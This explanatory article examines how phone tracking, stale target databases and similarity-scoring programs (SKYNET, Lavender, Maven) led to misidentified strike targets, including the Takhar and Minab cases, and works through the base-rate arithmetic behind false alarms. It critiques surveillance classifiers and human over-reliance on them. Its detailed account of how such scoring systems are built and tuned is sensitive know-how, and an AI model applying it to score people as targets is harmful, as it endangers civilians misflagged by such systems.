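Some fighters exchange phones on purpose. In 2014 The Intercept published the account of a former drone operator for the US Joint Special Operations Command who had also worked with the NSA. He said crews were in effect hunting phones in the hope that the right person was holding them, and that some targets knew this and had as many as 16 SIM cards. He said Taliban leaders would put their SIM cards in a bag at a meeting, mix them up and each leave with a different one. A White House spokeswoman replied that the government did not base its assessments on a single piece of information. The operator,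 who did not deny that other intelligence existed, said the strikes had certainly killed innocent people as well as terrorists.

### The Takhar strike

The most thorough study of such a case concerns an American air strike in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010. The US-led coalition announced it had hit Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor of the province. Local people said the dead were election campaigners travelling with a parliamentary candidate. They said the man the aircraft had been following was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had given up fighting years before and was living openly in Kabul. The strike killed him and nine other people.

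Kate Clark investigated the strike for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation in Kabul, and published *The Takhar Attack* in 2011. She spoke to survivors, relatives and Afghan officials and, unusually, to members of the US special operations force that had planned the attack. They told her that they had begun with phone numbers connected to Muhammad Amin and had come to believe he was using one particular SIM card. The user of that phone called himself Zabet Amanullah, which the analysts decided was an alias.

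In record linkage terms, the analysts had two names and one phone, and had to decide whether the names belonged to one man or two. Once they had settled on one man, they no longer counted the mismatch in the names as evidence against the link. When Clark pressed them about evidence that Zabet Amanullah was a separate person, they said that they had been tracking the phones, not the name. Amanullah was well known in Kabul and Takhar, so his life was easy to check, but Clark found that the analysts had not made basic inquiries about him.

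General David Petraeus, who then commanded the coalition forces, insisted there was no question who the man was, because his forces had watched him for days. But if the only reason for thinking he was Muhammad Amin was the phone in his pocket, watching where he went and whom he met could not confirm it. In March 2011 Michael Semple, a researcher on the Taliban, interviewed Muhammad Amin in person in Pakistan. The US military stood by its account, but the fact that Muhammad Amin was alive is very strong evidence that the link was wrong.

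### The school in Minab

The usual problem with matching buildings is that their use changes while their address stays the same. On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military.

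Sources differ on how many people died. Iranian state media gave 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* repeats that figure but notes that there is no final count. In April the county prosecutor lowered the Iranian toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026) repeats his list and, after looking for the names in other sources, records between 157 and 168 dead, including 123 to 125 children. The Bloomberg investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gave nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children.

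In March Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, who objected that every figure came from the Iranian government and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. Airwars' list of names largely answers her objection about the figures. As for the boys, an Iranian news agency that Airwars cites said they were on the ground floor and the girls were on the floor above.

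Airwars had to do some record linkage itself. It first counted an injured girl's brother and cousin as possible extra victims, then found that both were already named on its list. The list still has separate entries for Amirali Jadavi, aged eight, and Amir Ali Jadavi, a boy of unrecorded age, which may refer to the same child.

### Why the record stayed wrong

Satellite images reviewed by the American broadcaster NPR and cited by Airwars show that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg concluded from commercial images that the work, including separate entrances, was finished in 2017 or earlier. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted, and there was a soccer pitch beside them. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found the school in a local business listing.

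In 2019, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry, at least one American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and entered remarks about them into a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, and the remarks never reached military commanders. Analysts looked at the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times, as relayed by the Los Angeles Times, reported that the analyst told one other person that the building seemed to be a school, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

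Old pictures cannot be the whole explanation. Pictures from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall was built and after the painted walls appeared in commercial photographs. If the military's pictures were as sharp as the commercial ones, they already contained the evidence, and the targeting staff lacked a reason to look for it.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. It holds both the national target lists and the no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack, so the correction that could have saved the school belonged in the same database that listed it as a target. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository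 System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the updating. Both systems are now running, but the switch is years late, and MIDB is still authoritative under Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for both, did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the delay or the mislabelled school, but said that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources.

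MARS would not necessarily have prevented the strike. At least two tools that analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the target database, so even faster software would not receive those remarks. Keeping records current also takes a lot of work. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff updated several thousand outdated entries on North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

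### What investigators have found

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026 under a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike. He submitted his report in April. Officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months. But The Straits Times reported in mid-October that the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, and that advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report until after the November elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

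The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school, then said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base.

The only published official inquiry is by the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September. Its experts concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself, not at the compound next door, and found no evidence that the school was in military use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the experts considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target reckless, not just negligent, and saw reasonable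 grounds to call the attack a war crime. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The mission also says that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials instead say that an old classification put the building on the list. Both could be true if planners believed the building was a Guard facility and then received a report of a commander there. Without the Pentagon's report, outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

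### The dispute over blame

The former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the large staff who gather intelligence and build target lists years before a war. They said the compound was probably on a list that Centcom had kept for decades, and that the software in use was designed mainly to find unknown or moving targets, not known, fixed sites such as a naval base. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a program can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even an internet search could have turned up the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon program the Maven Smart System is named after, also faulted the people involved. According to The Decoder, he said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and called targeting a moribund career field.

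The officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged to Bloomberg, for the September investigation, that the data were out of date. They added that the demand for an overwhelming first assault, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours, cut the time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why those personnel expected this.

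They also point out that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and that Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if never compulsory. It is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised the alarm.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the error and left it in place for years before Maven handled it, which supports Albergotti's sources. Haste and misplaced trust explain why nobody caught it in the last days. On that point the later officials are better witnesses because they took part in the inquiry, but they are anonymous and said they could share only part of what they knew.

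The officials say that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Nothing published shows that Maven supplied the classification or decided on the attack. According to The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, confidence in the military label stayed high at each stage of human review. Albergotti describes Anthropic's language model Claude, which is built into Maven, as scanning and summarising documents, and does not connect it with the Minab file.

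Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. This supports the argument that software could have caught the error, but also suggests that the staff who expected Maven to warn them were relying on a check that Palantir had not yet built. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new function has already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many it misses.

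## Scoring people by their resemblance to known fighters

Voice comparison and record linkage both start from somebody the agency already has on file, but most members of a large armed group aren't on file. To find the others, the agency can study how known members use their phones and have software score everyone else by how similar their phone use is. A high score amounts to a claim that someone is probably a fighter, and the agency may make that claim without knowing their name.

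### From phone records to a score

Phone networks record the numbers, SIM card, handset, time and mast for each call. Software condenses a few weeks of these logs into counts for each phone, such as how many masts it used, how many nights it spent away from home and how many of its contacts are already on a watch list. Statisticians call these counts features.

Suppose K. changes his SIM card every month, travels between two towns and receives far more calls than he makes. A salesman with the same route and a prepaid phone could have almost identical features. The program would give the two men similar scores, because none of its features records why somebody travels.

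Yossi Sariel, who headed the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, described a "target machine" of this kind in a 2021 book. According to Human Rights Watch, the features he suggested include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Some of these may have been informative in peacetime, but a change of address distinguished hardly anyone once the war had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes.

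### Learning from known members alone

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, such as emails that people have marked as spam or as harmless. An agency knows some members of an armed group but rarely has a list of people it has confirmed to be non-members. Positive-unlabelled learning handles this situation by treating the known members as positive examples and everyone else as unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have.

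A man may be unlabelled because he isn't a member, or because he is one and the agency missed him. The data alone can't separate the two explanations, so every method has to assume something. Most assume that the known members are a random sample of all members, which the literature calls "selected completely at random". A program can then learn to tell people on file from people not on file, and one division converts its result:

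P(member | features) = P(on file | features) / c

Here c is the share of all members whom the agency has on file. If c is 10 per cent, and 2 per cent of the people with certain features are on file, then 20 per cent of the people with those features are members.

But agencies don't fill their files at random. They know about people they have captured, people who phoned somebody under surveillance and people senior enough to be worth watching. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) argues that the assumption of random labelling fails in most real problems. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the commercial example of highly active customers, who are more likely than others to leave the ratings that serve as labels. Similarly, a fighter who often uses the phone is more likely to be on file than one who sends notes.

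The effect can be large. In a hypothetical territory with 100,000 adults, 1,000 belong to an armed group. The agency has 100 of them on file, mostly commanders. The program looks only for people who change phones frequently.

| Group | People | On file | Change phones often | On file and change phones often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | 200 | 90 | 160 | 72 |
| Local fighters | 800 | 10 | 80 | 1 |
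| Civilians | 99,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 5,190 | 73 |

Of the 5,190 people who often change phones, 73 are on file, or 1.4 per cent. The agency divides this percentage by c, which is 0.1, and concludes that 14 per cent of the people who often change phones are members. In fact, 240 of them are, or under 5 per cent.

Testing the program on known members held back from training wouldn't expose the mistake. The program would recognise about 73 per cent of them, because they come from the same files as the members it was trained on, but only 24 per cent of all members.

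The ranking can be correct even when the percentages are wrong. Bekker and Davis describe a special case in which the members who look most like civilians are the least likely to be on file. If that is the only bias, people with higher scores are still more likely to be members than people with lower scores, and the agency errs only if it reads the score as a probability. However, agencies also choose whom to watch by family and district, so a program trained on files from one heavily watched neighbourhood could rank its shopkeepers above fighters from elsewhere.

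Statisticians who understand a bias can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of members who rarely get onto the files. In the table, a commander has a 45 per cent chance of being on file and a local fighter 1.25 per cent, so each commander on file should count as about two people and each local fighter as 80. This restores the right mix, but the ten local fighters on file now stand in for 800. The agency also has to know each group's chance of being on file, which depends on how many members it has missed.

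*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chances from the data instead. On images of handwritten digits with biased labels, its correction raised the precision of one standard method from 78.4 to 89.4 per cent. On a set of small photographs, the correction found more of the positives, but precision fell from 83.6 to 81.4 per cent. On data about Alzheimer's disease, accuracy rose only from 63.5 to 65.3 per cent. The researchers could check their results against the true answers, which an agency looking for hidden members does not have.

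An agency could at least check whether its known members look like a random selection of all members, using the quick statistical test that Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) offer in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. No correction helps if the known members are too much alike. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every label falls on the same example and the learning problem has no solution.

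### The SKYNET experiment

The National Security Agency's SKYNET program is unusually well documented for a system of this kind because test results leaked along with the description. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 slides dated June 2012 on a search for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

The analysts had "a handful of courier selectors" and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They chose not to trace whom the couriers called because they wanted the program to find strangers rather than the couriers' contacts. The search covered about 55 million selectors that the agency had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The program used 80 features. Some of these measured travel, because the known couriers moved between more phone masts than typical Pakistani users did.

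The first detector averaged the couriers' features and measured how close each selector came to that average. Early tests gave an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent. The detector did much worse when the analysts restricted the comparison group to selectors that had stayed in the region, which suggests that the earlier comparison group had been too easy to tell apart from the couriers.

The analysts then tried a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of masts. The share of trees that classify a person as a courier can serve as the score.

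The analysts tested the forest on seven known courier selectors, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. They trained it on six of them and on random Pakistani selectors, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each of the seven. They used 100,000 random selectors and assumed that none belonged to a courier. When they set the threshold so that the forest missed half the couriers, 0.18 per cent of the random selectors scored above it.

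Seven examples are very few, so the analysts looked for more in Anchory, an NSA store of intelligence reports. They searched one office's reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile phone numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has put the most readable copy of the main results online.

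| Method | False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Already watched, in top 500 | Already watched, in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, plus numbers from "courier" reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

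### Why these figures are weak evidence

With seven couriers, "missing half" means setting the threshold near the middle courier's score, so the false alarm rate is roughly the share of random selectors that scored higher than that one courier. A rate of 0.18 per cent is 180 selectors in 100,000, and 0.008 per cent is eight. If the middle courier had happened to travel less that month, both rates could have been very different. Seven couriers are also too few to estimate precisely what share of other couriers the forest would find. If it found four of the seven, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 18 to 90 per cent.

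Even that interval is valid only if the seven selectors listed in the slides belonged to seven different men who were typical of all couriers. One man may have used two of the selectors, in which case the forest was tested partly on someone whose data it had already been trained on. The test also covered only couriers the agency had managed to find. If more careful couriers carried no phone or rarely moved with it, the test does not measure how well the forest would detect them.

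The mean reciprocal rank, another summary of the test, is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so one or two high places can dominate it. For example, if one of seven couriers came second and another fifth, the average would be 1/10 even if the other five ranked in the tens of thousands. The measure got worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14, when the analysts added the extra numbers, but their closing slide pairs the second forest's false alarm rate with a rank of "~1/10", which fits the first forest better.

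The labels on the extra numbers were noisy, because a phone number in a report about a courier could belong to the courier, his brother or somebody the report's writer had ruled out. By keeping only numbers with interesting travel patterns, the analysts also trained the forest on their own assumptions about how couriers travel. They didn't record whether any of these numbers were also used as test cases. If some were, the lower false alarm rate partly reflects how the analysts chose them.

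The assumption that random selectors are innocent does little harm. Medical researchers face the same problem when a control group of supposedly healthy people includes undiagnosed patients, as *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes. If 2,000 of the 55 million selectors had belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would have contained about four. The test would have counted any of the four that scored highly as false alarms, making the forest look slightly worse than it was.

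The analysts' last measure of success was how many high-scoring selectors the agency had already "tasked", or put under surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, where random guessing would give 0.64, and wrote that this led them to believe they were on the right track. The random figure implies that the agency was already watching about 70,000 of the 55 million selectors, and very few of those can have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The overlap therefore shows that the forest gave high scores to people like those the agency already suspected, not that the suspicions were correct. The numbers taken from intelligence reports were probably more likely than others to be under surveillance, so adding them could have raised the count by itself. Another slide presents high scorers who were not under surveillance as discoveries, so the analysts could count any selector in the top 500 as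 a success, whether or not the agency was already watching it.

The forest probably detected a real pattern, since 21 is about 33 times the number expected by chance. That could help decide which phones an analyst should examine next. The analysts themselves called the results preliminary and wrote that "much remains" to be done. The slides do not link any score to a strike.

### Ahmad Zaidan's score

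One slide shows the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Some later accounts call him the top suspect in all of Pakistan, but the slide supports only the claim about selectors that had travelled to those two cities.

Zaidan reported on militant groups and had interviewed Osama bin Laden, so his phone's movements could easily have resembled a courier's. The same slide shows his number in TIDE, a US government database of terrorism suspects, and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. He has denied belonging to either group, and he later sued the US government.

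The membership claim came from the database, not the forest. An analyst might take the score and the database entry as confirming each other, but if the journalist's reporting trips caused both, the analyst would be counting the same evidence twice. The slide doesn't make clear whether the analysts considered him a success or an embarrassing result.

### How Lavender reportedly worked

The Israeli military reportedly used a similar method on a much larger scale in Gaza, with a system called Lavender. +972 Magazine (2024) and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of Lavender in April 2024, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. The officers are anonymous, and Meyer (2024) wrote in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their accounts.

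According to the officers, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior members of Hamas. That is 1.6 per cent of the population of 2.3 million. If nearly all of them were men, and adult men make up about a quarter of the population, Lavender marked roughly one adult man in sixteen.

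The best technical evidence is a public lecture that "Colonel Yoav", the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, before the war. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes him listing the steps. The unit took groups of known people, worked out their close circle of contacts, calculated features, ranked the results and set thresholds. Intelligence officers then gave feedback to improve the program. He said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day war of May 2021. Human Rights Watch reports that the lecture described positive-unlabelled learning, and believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

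Finding 200 targets in 2021 was easier than scoring a whole population. According to Ynetnews's report of the lecture, the system identified the leaders of rocket units within a large pool of known militants. A mistake there would usually mean choosing the wrong militant, whereas a mistake in scoring everybody in Gaza usually means choosing a civilian.

The feedback could also make the training data less representative. If officers review only people with high scores, they add only members who resemble those already on file, and the members the program scored too low stay out of the training data.

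### Lavender's training labels and threshold

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel hadn't known who Hamas's junior members were, because it hadn't routinely tracked them before the war. If the training examples came from people Israel had tracked, few of them were the junior members Lavender then had to find. The invented territory had the same problem, since its files mostly covered commanders although most members were local fighters. The military has not published the training data, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

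The labels also seem to have been too broad. One officer said that the data science team that trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He worked with that team, so he is a stronger source on this than most of the others would be. He said the training data included civil defence workers, such as firefighters and rescuers, and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that a program that learns these workers' calling patterns as signs of membership will also flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

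The threshold changed during the war. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that when they defined membership more broadly, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, relaying the Guardian, quotes an officer saying that superiors "really shouted at us" to bring more targets. Names added by lowering the threshold are likely to be wrong more often than those already on the list.

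People usually quote an accuracy figure of 90 per cent for Lavender. According to the officers, as Ynetnews also reports, the military approved wide use of the system after a random sample suggested that it was right that often. The sample covered several hundred names about two weeks into the war, and it could only measure accuracy at the threshold in use then. The checkers also asked whether people were affiliated with Hamas. If they defined affiliation as loosely as the training team did, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

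### The military's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, treats the statement as an attempt to correct the newspapers' description of Lavender.

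A database can hold both cross-referenced intelligence and a score calculated from it, so the second part of the denial may be true without contradicting the officers. The first part is hard to reconcile with a serving colonel's lecture about a tool that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. The military may mean that analysts make the identifications and the software only provides suggestions, or that the tool from 2021 was not Lavender.

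The lecture supports the officers' account of scoring and thresholds, but not their account of how the military used the scores in the war. Yoav insisted that people make the final decisions. The officers and the military disagree about this use, and their statements are the only evidence on it.

### Reports since Lavender

Reporting from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Israel has continued to use similar methods. The threat profiles that the Los Angeles Times described in 2026 rely on the same kind of comparison, and the system described in the Associated Press's 2025 investigation is the one that misidentified the high school students. Neither report gives a false alarm rate or the threshold for a strike.

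In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. It was not clear whether the unit had deployed the model. Its output could be ordinary sentences, with no score or threshold for anyone to question.

### Who counts as a member

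Someone has to decide who is a member before any of these programs can learn. The Israeli military says in its statement that a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. But Hamas also governed Gaza and employed tens of thousands of people, most of whom met neither condition.

A traffic police officer, for example, works for a ministry that Hamas runs, and his phone contains the numbers of security officials and probably some fighters. Under the military's own test, he is a target only if he also serves in the military wing or joins the fighting. But if the training examples included ministry staff, a high score for him would count as the program working correctly.

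A former fighter is harder to classify because his friends are still fighters and keep calling him after he leaves. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, says that a member of an armed group who permanently stops performing a combat role becomes a civilian again. One officer quoted by +972 said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed. Armies and families can disagree sharply about whether a man has left, as they did over Ahmad Turmus in Lebanon and Zabet Amanullah in Afghanistan.

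One of the officers asked whether someone who takes no salary from Hamas but helps "with all sorts of things" is an operative. Under the Red Cross guidance, such a helper loses his protection from attack while he carries ammunition to a firing position, but keeps it if he only buys food for fighters. Whether he is protected can therefore change within an hour. A score based on months of phone records can't change that fast, and the records wouldn't show what he was carrying.

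A fighter's brother is not a member under any of these definitions. But the two men may talk every day, live at the same address and sometimes share a phone. A program that starts from the close circle of known members will find the brother immediately, and could score him above a real fighter who stays off the phone.

The choice of definition can change the error rate without any change to the software. Suppose a program flags 100 people, of whom 60 belong to the military wing, 25 are police or civil defence workers and 15 are relatives or strangers. The program is 85 per cent accurate if it is meant to find anyone affiliated with Hamas, but only 60 per cent accurate if it is meant to find members of the military wing. Human Rights Watch points out that the Israeli military has used very broad definitions elsewhere, banning Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist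 groups". A program trained on labels that broad would learn to flag people with no involvement in fighting.

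## Base rates and false positives

When a program scores people to find targets, the share of its flags that are correct depends on its error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among the people searched. With the same error rates, most flags can be correct in one population and wrong in another. Agencies rarely know the base rate, so claims about accuracy often leave it out.

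### From counts to a formula

The table uses the same invented system, which misses 10 per cent of targets and flags 5 per cent of everyone else, and changes only the population. All the numbers are assumed.

| People searched | Real targets | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 18 | 4,999 | 0.4% |

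The top row might be the men in and around a trench, and the bottom row a whole town.

To get precision without drawing up a table each time, call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f. Then

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The top of the fraction is the share of everyone searched who are targets and set off a flag. The bottom adds the share who are not targets but set off a flag. For the middle row this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27 per cent. When targets are rare, the result depends mainly on whether f is smaller than b. If 1 person in 10,000 is a target and the false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, the system flags about ten other people for every target it finds.

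The same relationship is easier to use as odds:

odds that a flagged person is a target = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − m) / f]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before anyone ran the program. The second is the likelihood ratio of a flag, here 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. Multiplying prior odds of 20 to 980 by 18 gives 360 to 980, or 18 to 49 as before. The likelihood ratio comes from testing the software, and the prior odds come from what the agency knows about the population. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, warns that analysts often cite a large likelihood ratio or a tiny false alarm rate as if it were the chance that a flagged person is guilty. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

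Precision is also an average over everyone who scores above the threshold. Someone who scores just above it usually has a lower chance of being a target than that average, and someone who scores far above it has a higher one.

### SKYNET's 99,000 false alarms

The NSA's SKYNET trial scored Pakistani phones by how closely their use resembled that of known al-Qaeda couriers. At thresholds that missed half the couriers, two versions of the program had false alarm rates of 0.18 and 0.008 per cent. Among 55 million selectors (phone identifiers), those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* both give the larger number.

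Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which no public document gives. The table shows precision for three hypothetical totals, assuming each courier had one selector.

| Assumed couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

With 1,000 couriers, the prior odds are about 1 to 55,000. The better version has a likelihood ratio of 6,250 (0.5 / 0.00008), which would be excellent evidence in most settings, but at these odds the ratio would have to be about nine times larger for a flag to be as likely right as wrong.

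The figure of 4,400 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from eight false alarms in a test on 100,000 selectors, and a count that small can vary a lot by chance. The usual 95 per cent interval for a count of eight is about 3.5 to 15.8, which scales up to between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms. If there were 1,000 couriers, precision would be between 5 and 21 per cent. That range leaves out the added uncertainty from the analysts having only seven couriers to set the threshold.

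For nine flags in ten to be right, the program can raise at most one false alarm for every nine targets it finds. If it found 500 couriers, it could raise at most about 55 false alarms, or one per million selectors. A test on 100,000 random selectors could not confirm that rate, because many programs with higher false alarm rates would also usually produce no false alarms in the test.

The figures are less damning than they look, for two reasons. First, a false alarm in this trial was anyone flagged who wasn't a courier, so the 4,400 could include fighters, smugglers and other people of interest to an intelligence agency. Second, the program ranked selectors, and the slides the ACLU put online report results for the top 100 and top 500. An agency that examined only the top 500 could not have more than 500 false alarms. Precision at the top of the list was probably higher than in the table,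 but the slides don't give enough information to calculate it.

### One voice among 200 callers

The population searched matters just as much for voices. Assume that a voice system misses K. 5 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of other callers, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 950. This assumption is generous, because such a system would score about 0.20 on NIST's cost scale, where lower is better, while the most accurate system in the earlier table scored 0.366.

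If the agency searches a million callers for K., it should expect about 1,000 wrong matches and at most one right one, so precision is about 0.1 per cent. If an informant has seen K. enter a village where 200 people are using their phones, and the agency searches only those 200, the expected number of wrong matches drops to 0.2 and precision rises to 83 per cent. Because the software is unchanged, the improvement comes entirely from the informant's report.

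The informant's reliability is therefore crucial. The next table shows the results if K. may not be in the village. Its last column covers the case in which the system matches exactly one of the 200 callers.

| Chance that K. is one of the 200 | Chance that a matched caller is K. | Chance that the only matched caller is K. |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 70% | 82% |
| 10% | 32% | 34% |
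| 1% | 5% | 5% |

If K. is certainly present, a single match is very strong evidence that the system has found him, because a wrong match would require it both to miss K. and to match a stranger. If he may be elsewhere, the match could be wrong through the second error alone. Even if K. were a hundred miles away, a search of 200 callers would produce at least one match about 18 per cent of the time. An officer expecting K. could easily take that match as proof that the informant was right.

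The calculation also assumes that the other callers are unrelated to the target. If one of them is the target's brother and has a 10 per cent chance of matching, the 83 per cent falls to 76 per cent.

### What Lavender's 10 per cent measures

People can easily confuse Lavender's reported error rate with other error rates. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the system has a "10% error rate". The figure comes from the random check mentioned earlier, which covered people the system had already selected, according to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). Such a check can estimate the share of flags that were wrong, here 10 per cent, which means a precision of 90 per cent. It can't measure the false alarm rate or the miss rate, because those also depend on the people the system did not flag.

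If 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, the false alarm rate was about 0.16 per cent of all non-members. It could not have been 10 per cent, which would mean about 230,000 wrongly flagged people in Gaza's population of 2.3 million. The 0.16 per cent rate is close to the 0.18 per cent for the first SKYNET forest, but the list's precision would have been 90 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the forest with 1,000 couriers. The main reason for this gap in precision is the base rate. At least 1.4 per cent of Gaza's residents would have been members, compared with 0.002 per cent of the Pakistani selectors.

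The figure of 3,700 looks more exact than it is. If the sample of several hundred names contained 300, of which 30 were wrong, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 1.7 percentage points

and the 95 per cent interval for the share of wrong names is roughly 6.6 to 13.4 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that is between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to about 3,000 to 4,400.

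These ranges cover only sampling error. They don't cover mistakes by the checkers, who may have relied on some of the same intelligence that went into the score. If the checkers always recognised a real member but wrongly approved one non-member in three, the true share of wrong names would be 15 per cent, or 5,550 people, which is outside both ranges.

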